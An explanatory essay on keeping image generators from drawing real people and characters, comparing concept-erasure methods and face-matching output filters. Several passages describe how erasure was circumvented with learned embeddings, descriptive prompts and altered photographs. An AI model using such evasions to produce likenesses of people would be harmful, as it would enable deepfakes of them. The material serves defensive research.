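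Greene and colleagues conclude that rewriting greatly limited DALL·E 3's usefulness for political deepfakes in their study. That is plausible for prompts like the one about Walz, which is generic enough to fit thousands of politicians. But they analysed the text of the prompts and the services' decisions, not the faces in the pictures, so the 1 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a likeness remained after the name was removed.

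## Removing a person from the model by concept erasure

Rewriting a prompt removes the person's name, but the generator can still draw their face if the remaining words are enough to produce it. In concept erasure, a developer instead alters the trained model so that each name on a list produces a stranger or a generic figure. The user gets a picture rather than a refusal, so someone can still make a birthday card for a nephew called Tobin Quell even if that name is on the list.

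An erasure method has to stop the model from drawing the people on the list without degrading its pictures of everyone else. Either aim is easy to meet alone, because an unedited model still draws everyone else as well as before, and a model that can no longer draw anyone can't draw the people on the list.

### How a name reaches the picture

Researchers have developed most erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public. Its text embeddings influence the picture through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies every word's embedding by two matrices of learned numbers. The first product, the key, determines which patches of the picture the word affects, and the second, the value, determines what the word contributes there. In a prompt for Quell in a garden, the key for "Quell" should match the patches where a face is forming, and the value should carry that face's features.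 Many erasure methods change these matrices or the numbers that pass through them.

### Training the model away from a name

One early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains a copy of the model to do the opposite of what the original does with the name. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, set out its objective. Training minimises the average of

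|ε_θ(x, c) − [ε₀(x, ∅) − η(ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x, ∅))]|²

Here x is a partly finished image, c is the name and ∅ is a blank prompt. The original model's prediction of the noise in the image is ε₀, and the copy's prediction is ε_θ, where θ is the set of weights that training adjusts. η sets the strength.

The difference ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x, ∅) is what the name adds to the prediction. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of this difference, whereas the objective subtracts it. Suppose a single number again represents "wears a diving helmet", and it is 0.1 for a blank prompt and 0.8 for Quell's name. With η = 1, the copy learns to predict 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 when it receives the name, so the name steers the picture away from the helmet. A negative prompt has a similar effect, but the provider has to add it to each request, while ESD builds the effect into the weights.

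A related method, concept ablation, trains a copy of the model to respond to a name as the original responds to a broader term. The copy might respond to "English springer" as the original does to "dog", and to "Tobin Quell" as it does to "a man".

### Sending a name to a substitute

A closed-form edit solves for the new weights directly instead of training them gradually. It replaces a key or value matrix W with the matrix W′ that minimises

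Σ |W′fᵢ − Wgᵢ|² + λ Σ |W′pⱼ − Wpⱼ|²

Each fᵢ is the embedding of a listed text, and gᵢ is the embedding of its substitute. Each pⱼ is the embedding of a text whose effect should stay the same, and λ sets how much preservation counts. The first sum makes the listed texts behave like their substitutes, and the second penalises changes to the preserved texts. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, give the solution for an objective of this form:

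W′ = (Σ W gᵢ fᵢᵀ + λ Σ W pⱼ pⱼᵀ)(Σ fᵢ fᵢᵀ + λ Σ pⱼ pⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers and W is the single row (1, 1, 0). W outputs one number, which stands for how strongly a text pushes the picture towards Quell's face. The name has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and its substitute, "an old sailor", has (0, 0, 1). The developer wants to preserve "an old sailor" and some everyday words about the sea, which together have the embedding (0, 1, 0). With λ = 1, the second bracket is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. In the first bracket, the substitute contributes nothing because W maps it to 0, and the sea words contribute (0, 1, 0). The new matrix is therefore W′ = (0, 1, 0).

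| Text | Embedding | Push towards Quell before | Push after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Misspelled name | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Description | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| An old sailor | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

All three ways of asking for Quell worked equally well before the edit. Afterwards the name has no effect and the misspelling has little, but the description keeps four-fifths of its push. It survives because it depends mostly on the second entry, which the developer chose to preserve for people who want ordinary pictures of the sea. Adding the description to the list would weaken it, but would also alter those ordinary pictures, and Quell has many other possible descriptions. (Real embeddings are less tidy, and some misspellings may lie much further from the name.)

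Fine-tuning is harder to analyse because its effects can spread to related prompts, but ESD's objective contains only the name, so the training doesn't test what a description produces. The closest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that adding a character's name as a negative prompt only about halved the number of characters that descriptions produced. An erased model doesn't receive the name when a user types a description, so it could well block fewer characters.

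### MACE and the celebrity test

Lu and colleagues designed MACE, a three-stage method, to erase up to 100 concepts at once, while earlier methods typically handled fewer than five.

MACE's first stage applies the closed-form edit to the words around the name and leaves the name itself alone. These words need editing because a text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of Tobin Quell" even the embedding of "photo" carries some information about Quell. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. The edit makes "photo" in the prompt about Quell behave like "photo" in "a photo of a person".

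In the second stage, MACE uses eight pictures from the original model to train a small addition to the key and value matrices for each person. The training weakens the name's influence on the patches where the person appears. It concentrates on the later steps of generation, because in the early steps the face is still vague and could become anyone's. Changing the early steps to erase one person named Paul could affect everyone else named Paul. The third stage merges all the additions into one set of matrices with another closed-form solution.

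To score the result, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew well enough for the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face recogniser, to identify them over 99 per cent of the time. They erased 100 and retained the other 100. If E is the share of pictures of erased people that the detector still identifies correctly, and R is the same share for retained people, the combined score is the harmonic mean

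H = 2 / (1/(1 − E) + 1/R)

A harmonic mean is low if either value is low. A model that draws no recognisable people has E = 0 and R = 0, so H is 0. An ordinary average of 1 − E and R would be 50 per cent. The table shows what each part of MACE contributed, in per cent.

| Version | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5 | 93.9 | 6.8 |
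| Edit to surrounding words only | 67.8 | 85.1 | 46.7 |
| With additions for each person, simply averaged | 0.1 | 32.2 | 48.7 |
| With additions merged by the closed-form solution | 18.7 | 61.8 | 70.2 |
| Full MACE, with training focused on later steps | 4.3 | 84.6 | 89.8 |

The third version erased people almost perfectly, but it made two-thirds of the pictures of retained people unrecognisable. Full MACE produced a few more recognisable faces of erased people, but its score for retained people fell by only about nine points.

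If a recogniser doesn't find the erased person in a picture, the erasure counts as a success, whether the model drew someone else or ruined the picture. Lu and colleagues found that models edited with ESD often drew no face when asked for an erased celebrity, so they also reported the share of pictures that contained a face.

Lu and colleagues tested synonyms on objects instead of celebrities, because people agree more about synonyms for objects. They erased each of ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, and then requested it by three synonyms. After erasure, CLIP recognised the object in 8.5 per cent of pictures when the prompt used the original word and in 10.5 per cent when it used a synonym, down from 98.6 and 83.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the edit extends beyond the exact word. But a synonym for "airplane" is a word or two with nearly the same meaning, so it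 is more like a person's nickname than a description of them.

### Erased people who came back

A year before MACE, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested whether seven methods, including ESD and Unified Concept Editing, an early closed-form method, really erased concepts. When they requested two film actors by name, the GIPHY detector recognised the actors in an average of 8 per cent of pictures. The average rose to about 66 per cent when they replaced the names with specially computed embeddings that correspond to no ordinary word. (The paper's text gives 67 per cent, but its results for the individual methods average 65.6.) The detector recognised the actors in 91 per cent of the unedited model's pictures.

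No method withstood the test. With learned inputs, recognition of the actors ranged from 47 per cent for the most resistant method to 77 per cent for the least. The researchers did not change any weights when learning these inputs, so the edited models must still have been able to draw the actors. An input learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased also produced that style on the original model. This suggests that the edit changed which inputs led to the style without removing it.

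Pham and colleagues concluded that the seven methods acted largely as input filters. This is unsurprising for two of them, negative prompts and a refinement called Safe Latent Diffusion, because neither alters the model's weights. The finding is more damaging for the other five, which their developers had presented as ways to remove a concept from the model.

The test needed access to the model's weights. Users of a hosted service can only type text, so the closest they can get to the test is typing a made-up word. The result therefore matters most for models that people can download and run without separate filters, which are also the models for which erasure would be most valuable.

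### Damage to other faces

Later research has paid more attention to the people and things that a developer wants to keep, which erasure can also damage. When Tian and colleagues used MACE to erase 100 artists' styles, the share of recognisable pictures of 100 celebrities fell from 89 to 11 per cent, although none of those celebrities was meant to be erased. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) used MACE to erase ten dog breeds. A classifier then recognised the remaining breeds in only 1.5 per cent of pictures.

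A likely cause is that similar concepts share features. An embedding for Quell contains his distinctive features and many of the features common to faces. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) try to separate the two with CARE, a method that edits the value vectors in the cross-attention layers while the model generates a picture.

Suppose the value vector for Quell's name is t = (1, 1), where the first number stands for his peculiarities and the second for faces in general. Another man's vector is v = (0, 1). An earlier method, AdaVD, removes from v whatever lies in the direction of t:

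v′ = v − δ × (t·v / t·t) × t

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The gate δ is close to 0 when v and t have a low cosine similarity, and it rises as they become more alike. With δ = 1, erasing Quell changes the other man's vector to (−0.5, 0.5), which removes half of the information about the other man's face.

CARE replaces t in the subtraction with

d = (average of b bᵀ + γI)⁻¹ t

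where each b is the value vector of a concept to retain, I is the identity matrix and γ is a small positive number. The inverse shrinks those parts of t that the retained concepts also use. With one retained vector, b = (0, 1), and γ = 0.2, d is (5, 0.83). The other man's vector becomes (−0.16, 0.97), which is nearly unchanged, while Quell's becomes (−0.14, 0.81). Quell still has a face, but it has lost what made it his.

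Upman and colleagues erased three celebrities one at a time and measured the effect on four others using FID, a distance between two sets of images that is 0 when their statistics match. CARE changed the other faces less than AdaVD did in 11 of 12 comparisons. When Bruce Lee was erased, for example, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE, 13.1 with AdaVD and 71.2 with MACE. They checked the erasure itself by using CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its prompt. This is weaker evidence than a face recogniser would give, because a low score doesn't establish that the person is unrecognisable.

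CARE can also protect too much. When γ was very small, pictures of Bruce Lee matched his name almost as well as before the edit. The erasure was also weaker when the people chosen to be retained were closely related to the target, because the method then protected some of the features it was supposed to remove.

The same trade-off appears with characters. CARE erased Snoopy more thoroughly than AdaVD and did less damage to Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu. But when Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did.

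### Text-side and picture-side erasure

Recent methods differ in what triggers the edit, which probably affects how well they work on prompts that describe the person instead of naming them. CARE's gate depends on the value vectors of the prompt's words. If a description produces vectors unlike those recorded for the name, the gate stays nearly shut and the edit has little effect.

Tian and colleagues' method also works on the text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features from a dictionary. Theirs uses at most 64 of its 524,288 features for each fragment of text. To erase Quell, the method finds the features that his name activates, discards any that also appear for retained people or in 1,000 ordinary captions, and suppresses the rest. It also uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error to decide whether a prompt contains a target. If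 the prompt doesn't, the method leaves the original embedding unchanged.

That test is in effect a prompt classifier inside the text encoder, as the paper's title indicates, which explains why the method does so little damage. With 50 celebrities erased, the detector recognised none of them, and it recognised 89.1 per cent of the pictures of retained people, the same as for the unedited model. At suitable settings, the classifier correctly left more than 95 per cent of prompts alone in a test on 10,000 prompts from real Stable Diffusion users, which the researchers had not used in training. A wrong decision alters a picture slightly instead of causing a refusal, so errors matter less than they would for an ordinary filter.

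Shi and colleagues weaken the target's embedding and strengthen those of its neighbours, which the method finds automatically. For Bill Clinton, these included Hillary Clinton, Joe Biden and Al Gore. The method then finds any patches of the picture that still respond to the target and blanks the corresponding internal features. In tests that asked for an erased celebrity and a retained one in the same picture, the detector recognised the erased person in 0 to 1.3 per cent of cases and the retained one in 93 to 97 per cent. Erasure was less complete for dog breeds. With ten breeds erased, accuracy on the others stayed at 92 per cent, but a classifier still recognised the erased breeds in 27 per cent of pictures. When several concepts are on the list, the method first compares the prompt with them by words and embeddings to decide which edits to apply, so a prompt that describes a person without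 naming them could get past this step.

In *GRACE*, by contrast, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) base the gate on the developing picture. They generate pictures of the target from varied prompts and find the directions in which the generator's internal features vary most. They then train small additions to the network that mainly change features along those directions. During generation, an addition activates when the picture's features point strongly in those directions. In principle, this could catch Quell even if the user described him, since the same face should produce similar features whatever the prompt.

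*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a video generator's internal activity instead of the text. The method compares prompts with and without the target to find the relevant features, then uses them to mark where the target appears in each frame. It suppresses the target only in those areas, so a person can be removed without removing the scenery. The reported gains over the strongest competing method are 34.5 per cent in erasure accuracy and 8.3 per cent in SSIM, a measure of how closely two images match. These figures combine different kinds of concept, with no separate results for faces, misspelled names or descriptions.

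The table gives the recognition results for people, in per cent. CARE is missing because its developers did not use a face recogniser.

| Method | People erased together | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 100 | 4.3 | 84.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder (Tian and colleagues) | 50 | 0 | 89.1 |
| GRACE | 50 | 3.3 | 83.0 |
| Neighbour-aware erasure (Shi and colleagues) | 1 | 0–1.3 | 93.3–96.7 |

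Small differences between rows mean little because the test conditions varied. With 50 people erased, MACE scored 84.6 per cent on retained people in Tian and colleagues' test but 78.6 per cent in Gong and colleagues' test, which used a slightly newer version of Stable Diffusion.

### What the robustness tests cover

The figures in the table and the CARE results come from prompts with correctly spelled names. They don't measure what happens when a user misspells the name or describes the person without naming them. The recent robustness tests have mostly used more sophisticated attacks.

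Gong and colleagues ran two kinds of automated attack on models from which they had erased one singer. The first produced text prompts, and the second supplied embeddings directly. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the singer.

| Model | Automated prompts | Automated embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.5 | 89.5 |
| ESD | 12.5 | 65.0 |
| MACE | 6.5 | 43.5 |
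| GRACE | 2.0 | 36.0 |

The results support Pham and colleagues' conclusion from three years earlier, though the newer methods did better than ESD. Text alone rarely brought the singer back. Embeddings brought the singer back in more than a third of pictures even with GRACE, whose picture-dependent gate might have been expected to stop them. The test covered only one singer, and the researchers were comparing their own method with its competitors.

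Other tests provide less evidence about identity. Tian and colleagues attacked their sparse autoencoder with prompts designed to restore nudity. The attack succeeded 13 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent against MACE and 76 per cent against ESD. Shi and colleagues also report a low success rate for automated prompts against their method. Upman and colleagues did not test CARE against disguised prompts.

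A hosted service has more reason to worry about the untested cases. Its users can't supply embeddings, but they can describe a character without naming it, such as "the one-eyed lighthouse keeper from the films". Researchers could test this with little new equipment by erasing the 50 characters that He and colleagues used, sending the existing descriptions to the edited model, and counting how many characters a vision-language model still recognises in the images.

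For downloadable models, it also matters whether the edit is part of the weights. ESD and MACE change the weights. CARE, GRACE, EraseSAE and the sparse autoencoder of Tian and colleagues leave the original weights unchanged and add a component that acts during generation. Anyone who has both parts can run the model without the component, much as they could switch off an output filter, so these four methods suit a provider that keeps its model on its own computers.

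### Leaving a person out of the training data

A developer could instead remove a person's pictures before training, so that the model never learns the face. Pham and colleagues have some evidence that this removes a concept more thoroughly than erasure does. To check that learned inputs recovered concepts already in a model rather than adding new ones, they compared concepts that were well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data with others that were probably absent. They also trained two small generators on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second generator's data. In both experiments, learned inputs worked much worse for the missing concepts.

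Excluding a person from a trained model, however, requires retraining it, and Lu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time for retraining Stable Diffusion. Upman and colleagues collected timings in which erasing ten concepts and generating ten pictures took about nine minutes with MACE and 22 seconds with CARE. A person who objects after a model's release could therefore have their name erased the same day, but would have to wait until the next model is trained to be excluded from it.

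Filtering training data is also imperfect. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on data filtered for explicit content, but a detector found 586 exposed body parts in the pictures it generated from a standard set of prompts, compared with 743 for version 1.4. Excluding a person is harder than excluding nudity, which a single detector can recognise whoever is naked. To exclude Quell, a developer would have to find every picture of him, including those with a misspelled caption or none, and decide whether to remove pictures of fans dressed as him. For a real person, the developer would also need reference photographs, which people who want fewer pictures of themselves in circulation may not want to provide.

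Some commercial models cannot draw certain politicians even when a prompt names them, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer excluded them from the training data or intervened later. In either case, someone with the weights can still train the model further on photographs of a person's face. Pham and colleagues excluded such training from their experiment because it would have made recovery trivial. A generator can also copy a face from an uploaded photograph, even if the person's name is missing or erased from the model.

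Exclusion and erasure work best together. When training a model, a developer can exclude the people it already knows it must protect. If others object later, it can erase them from that model and exclude them from the next one.

### From a hundred people to thousands

The largest of these celebrity tests erased 100 people, but a provider that protected every public figure would need a list of many thousands. Lu and colleagues found that MACE's combined score fell as the number of people erased rose from 10 to 100, and warned that this could limit its use for erasing thousands. Gong and colleagues measured the same trend on a smaller scale. The table gives the percentage of retained people who were recognised, which was 90.1 before any erasure.

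| People erased | MACE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| 20 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 78.6 | 83.0 |

As the number of people erased with GRACE rose from 20 to 50, the share of retained celebrities the model drew recognisably fell by about 0.13 percentage points per additional person. There is no particular reason to expect the decline to stay linear, but if it did, the share would reach zero by the time 700 people had been erased. The damage would have to level off considerably for erasing thousands of people to be practical.

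The sparse autoencoder may scale better because its running time does not depend on the number of people erased, and its classifier leaves most prompts unchanged. But it needs features that the target shares with nobody on the retained list. Those may be scarce for someone like Chris Pine, because many other actors are called Chris and "pine" is also a tree. The longer the retained list, the fewer features the method can safely suppress. The 50 erased celebrities were also among the 200 whose names the researchers had used to train the autoencoder, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would erase someone whose name was not used in training.

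A provider could at least shorten the list by erasing only people the model can draw. These tests used celebrities whom the generator drew almost perfectly, but many public figures are too obscure for it to have learned their faces. Erasing them would risk damaging other faces without protecting anyone. To decide whom to erase, the provider could prompt the unedited model for each person by name and by description, then check the pictures with a face recogniser. Casey Wilson would be on the list for the SDXL models but not for the Flux models, unless a description produced her likeness.

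## Recognising the person in the output

Unlike concept erasure, an output filter leaves the generator alone and examines the finished picture. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An evasion succeeds only if the output shows the protected person recognisably.
2. If people can recognise someone in a picture, software can recognise them too.
3. The software can do this without blocking many pictures of other people.
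4. Therefore an output filter can stop successful evasions, however the user worded the request.

If this is right, the provider doesn't have to anticipate tricks. The strength of the argument depends on the recogniser, which for real people is usually a face matcher.

### How a face matcher works

The provider builds a gallery of protected people by using a face-recognition network to turn one or more reference photographs of each person into face embeddings. The network is trained to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings. When the generator finishes a picture, the software finds each face, crops and straightens it, and computes its embedding. It compares that embedding with every entry in the gallery and blocks the picture if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold.

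Suppose a fictional prime minister, Ilse Marrow, has the gallery embedding (0.6, 0.8). A generated face with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to hers, and one with the embedding (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.60. A threshold of 0.7 blocks only the first face. Real thresholds can be much lower, because unrelated faces score close to zero when embeddings have hundreds of numbers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the forum 4chan, treated two faces as the same person if their similarity exceeded 0.3.

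A matcher makes a false match when a stranger scores above the threshold, and a false non-match when the right person scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both rates for commercial algorithms. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* says the best ones missed 0.25 to 0.35 per cent of true matches in 2020. For visa photographs, the threshold allowed one false match per million comparisons. But those were posed photographs in good light, and a generator can draw Marrow in profile, in shadow or in oil paint.

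### Caricatures and lookalikes

People may recognise Marrow more easily in a caricature than in a photograph. In the user study for *CariGANs* (2018), a system that turns photographs into caricatures, participants recognised people more often in artists' drawings than in any machine-made picture, including some that looked almost like photographs. Software has had more difficulty with caricatures. The matcher in *Cross-modal Multi-task Learning for Graphic Recognition of Caricature Face* (2020) failed to pair some heavily exaggerated drawings with the right photograph, although people still could.

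Exaggeration alone may not be the cause. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018) found that exaggerating what is distinctive about each face made a network better at telling people apart. A toy embedding shows how this can happen. Its first number stands for what all faces share, and the other two stand for peculiarities. If Marrow's photograph is (1, 0.5, 0) and another woman's is (1, 0, 0.5), their similarity is 0.80. A caricature that doubles Marrow's peculiarities is (1, 1, 0). Its similarity is still 0.95 to her own photograph but only 0.63 to the other woman's.

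An artist's drawing also changes line, colour and texture, which could explain why the two studies disagree. Both are old, and newer networks may be better at recognising people in drawings. Missing a caricature matters less under a rule like OpenAI's current one, which seems to permit obvious cartoons of politicians.

Lookalikes cause the opposite error, a false match. Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, found that pairs of lookalikes scored very high on a state-of-the-art matcher and significantly raised its false match rate. They trained a second classifier to tell lookalikes from true matches, and it misclassified about 2.7 per cent of each.

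It is not unusual for someone to have a double in a large enough collection of faces. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) reviews an experiment with two collections of photographs. When the threshold allowed a false match in 1 per cent of comparisons, at least 97 per cent of the people in each collection matched somebody else. When the threshold was ten times stricter, almost nobody in one collection matched somebody else, but 92 per cent of people in the other still did.

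These errors affect some users more than others. A woman who happens to look like Marrow may be refused every time she uploads her own photograph. A novelist's generated picture of an invented judge, not based on a real person, could look identical to one that somebody else obtained by describing Marrow. If the rule forbids deception rather than likeness, the filter has to check the request as well as the output.

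### Figures without a usable face

Suppose a picture shows Marrow from behind, in her familiar yellow raincoat, at the door of her official residence. Many viewers would recognise her, but a face matcher would have no face to compare.

Software can also recognise people by clues other than the face. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2015) describes a system that also uses the body, the scene, and attributes such as age and gender. In one example, it needed the attributes to recognise a surfer. *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016) found that a handful of tagged photographs could be enough to identify someone on social media even when the head was obscured. *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* (2026) describes a way to identify people in video by how they move during everyday actions, whereas earlier work relied on how they walk.

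These systems typically choose among the people in a photo collection or a household. A filter covering thousands of protected people would probably block many strangers in yellow raincoats. The method suits fictional characters better, since few people other than Quell wear a brass diving helmet.

Software may also fail to recognise a fully visible face that people can recognise. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) presents a privacy tool that slightly alters the faces in a photograph. It is intended to stop software from extracting a person's identity while friends still recognise them from their hair, clothes, build and a rough impression of the face. Where such a tool works, it is a counterexample to the premise that software can recognise anyone whom people can.

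A picture may also identify a person without showing their likeness. If a picture shows a sailor with an invented face at the helm of a yacht as it hits the harbour wall at Harwick, anyone who followed the regatta knows which captain it is about. If a successful evasion must reproduce the captain's appearance, this picture doesn't count as one, and the argument still holds. But a false story about the captain could do as much damage with an invented face as with the real one, and a face matcher wouldn't detect the invented one.

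### False alarms in a large gallery

An output filter compares each face with many protected people, so false matches add up as chance collisions do on a long blocklist. For matchers that make each comparison separately, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the same formula, with f as the false match rate for one comparison and N as the number of people in the gallery:

1 − (1 − f)^N

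When the chance of wrongly blocking an unprotected face is small, it is close to N × f, the number of protected people times the false match rate. With 10,000 protected people and a false match rate of one in a million, the chance is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1 per cent. For a group picture with four unprotected faces, the chance of a wrong block is nearly 4 per cent.

A false match rate of one in a million is a realistic setting. ROC (2025), a company that sells face recognition, reported NIST results for border checks at that rate.

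Suppose 1,000 of a million generated faces belonged to protected people. If the matcher caught nearly all of them but also flagged about 10,000 other faces, only about one match in eleven would be correct. That might be tolerable if the service responded to a match by drawing a new face or running a second check, but not if it accused the user of breaking the rules.

For a gallery of a million people, the false alarm rate would be 63 per cent. To keep it at 1 per cent, the provider would need a false match rate of about one in 100 million per comparison, and at that stricter threshold it would miss more true matches.

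A gallery's size alone does not make it unworkable, however. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms don't make each comparison separately. Some adjust their scores so that the false alarm rate stays constant as the gallery grows. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, reports that it ranked first in a NIST test that searched 12 million identities. That test used police mugshots, which are more uniform than a generator's output.

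The false alarm rate also differs between groups of people, because a face is usually more likely to match someone of similar age, sex and origin. Suppose a gallery contains 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B. Let the false match rate be one in a million within group A, five in a million within group B, and one in ten million between the groups. The approximate false alarm rates are then

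Group A: 8,000 × 0.000001 + 2,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.82 per cent

Group B: 2,000 × 0.000005 + 8,000 × 0.0000001 = 1.08 per cent

Group B has more false alarms although it makes up only a fifth of the gallery. A provider that measured only the average could miss this.

Generated faces may add a problem that tests on photographs don't measure. Alper and colleagues found that generators often give unfamiliar names much the same generic face. If that face resembled a protected actor, that actor's gallery entry could cause thousands of wrong blocks. An engineer could at least find the entry in the logs and require a higher match score for it.

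A second check can also remove some false matches. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) uses the best-matching person's other photographs in the gallery to predict whether that person is really the one in the picture. If the face is Marrow's, her other photographs should also rank near the top, whereas a stranger may resemble her in only one. The method worked with four matchers, even on blurred pictures and faces in sunglasses, but the tests used photographs of real people.

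### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model doesn't need a gallery. The provider can ask it who appears in the picture, or whether the picture breaks a written policy. The model can recognise Quell by his helmet, read a name on a lifejacket and connect the yellow raincoat with the official residence. It can also recognise cartoon animals and robots, which a matcher for human faces can't. But it can recognise only the people and characters it learned about in training, unless the provider supplies reference pictures, and its answers have no reliable error rate per comparison.

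Cui and colleagues needed to separate images of celebrities from images of other people. When they asked one of Google's Gemini models who appeared in each picture, it often mistook ordinary people for celebrities. They therefore asked it first to name the person from a cropped face, and then to confirm or correct that answer after seeing the whole picture. This method was right for 88 of 100 test images, compared with 68 for a classifier trained on a fixed list of celebrities.

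The test used only 100 images, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 80 to 93 per cent. The accuracy is also not comparable with a false match rate of one in a million, because the test measured how well the system separated celebrities from everyone else. The second request told the model to treat good lighting and a clean background as signs of a celebrity. Those signs would be less useful to an output filter, since generators can make anyone look professionally photographed.

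Some models decline to identify anyone in an image, so a provider could not use them as identity filters without changing that behaviour. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from part of its testing for this reason. In another test, altered photographs of public figures passed a Google model's check for public figures in uploaded images 86 per cent of the time. The paper did not test whether a separate face matcher would have stopped the finished pictures.

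A face matcher and a vision-language model make different mistakes, so a provider could use them together. The matcher could search the gallery with little compute and send close matches to the model, which would compare the two faces and examine the rest of the picture. The model would also have to check some pictures without a match, because the matcher would never flag the figure in the raincoat.

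### People missing from the gallery

A matcher can't protect anyone who isn't in its gallery, and a provider would naturally start with famous people. Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board in early 2026 and found 24,105 sexual images and videos that they classified as AI-made depictions of real people. About 56 per cent of these, and 60 per cent of the videos, showed people who were not celebrities, so a gallery of famous people would miss them.

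The requests were even less concentrated on famous people. Of 16,876 requests on the board, 75 per cent concerned people who were not celebrities, and these often included a photograph. Some users who fulfilled requests accepted only those about private individuals, and some asked for the person's name and relationship to the requester.

The images showed about 2,700 celebrities, and the 50 most frequent accounted for 38 per cent of the celebrity material. By these figures, a gallery of those 50 people would cover about 17 per cent of all the items. Adding the other 2,650 or so would raise coverage to 44 per cent, the most that any list of celebrities could reach.

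Cui and colleagues contrast their 56 per cent with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. Part of the difference arises because the earlier research included a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. The two-step classifier behind the 56 per cent figure could also count a little-known actor as a private person, although Cui and colleagues defined celebrity broadly, to include anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform.

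An output filter on commercial services would not have stopped most of this material, because downloadable models can run without one. One family of these models produced about 42 per cent of the fully generated images, and another produced two-thirds of the videos.

Hosted services need a different check for private individuals. If a user uploads a photograph, the service can compare the face in the output with that one photograph instead of a gallery. With N = 1, the false alarm rate is one in a million rather than 1 per cent. The check wouldn't identify the person, but the service could use it to refuse to put a face from an uploaded photograph into a sexual image. A filter that blocks all sexual images protects people without comparing faces, but it doesn't stop other harmful fakes, such as a picture of a neighbour shoplifting.

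### Objections to enrolling faces

Adding private individuals to the gallery would protect them too, but it would also create a large database of faces. Alper and colleagues point out that no comprehensive gallery of reference photographs exists, and people who object to AI companies using their face may not want to give one of those companies a photograph of it. If the database leaked, people could not change their faces as they would a password. Storing embeddings instead of photographs helps somewhat, but a thief could still use the embeddings to recognise people and might be able to reconstruct similar faces from them.

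The law also limits what a provider can collect. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs explicit consent, or one of a few other exceptions, to process biometric data to identify people. An ordinary photograph doesn't usually count as biometric data, but a face embedding made to identify its subject does. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Collecting photographs of a list of named politicians may fall outside that ban, but the provider would still have to comply with the GDPR. In the United States, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets people sue for damages.

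Voluntary enrolment addresses much of this. A person who wants protection can submit photographs, consent to their use for blocking, and withdraw later. Sora's cameo feature recorded people's likenesses with their consent, and a provider could use the same kind of recording to block pictures of a person as well as permit them. The provider would have to check that people enrol only their own faces, perhaps with a live selfie like the one in Google's complaint process. Otherwise, anyone could block pictures of a rival. Politicians could also enrol to prevent satire, so enrolment should not automatically override a rule that permits satire.

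Even if everyone in the gallery has consented, the matcher also has to scan people who aren't in it. If a user uploads a holiday photograph and asks for a new background, the software computes embeddings for friends who never enrolled. The provider can greatly reduce the privacy risk by deleting those embeddings within seconds and using them for nothing else, but it has still scanned the friends' faces and may need a legal basis for doing so.

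Voluntary enrolment also reaches only people who know about it. Many of those depicted on 4chan would have had no reason to enrol beforehand and might never learn that the images exist. People would also have to enrol with each company separately unless the companies shared a registry, which would be more convenient but a more attractive target for thieves.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

A filter that checks the output still needs a way to recognise the person in it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion was meant to block sexual content but did not check for violence and gore. For text, an output filter can be as simple as a blocklist.

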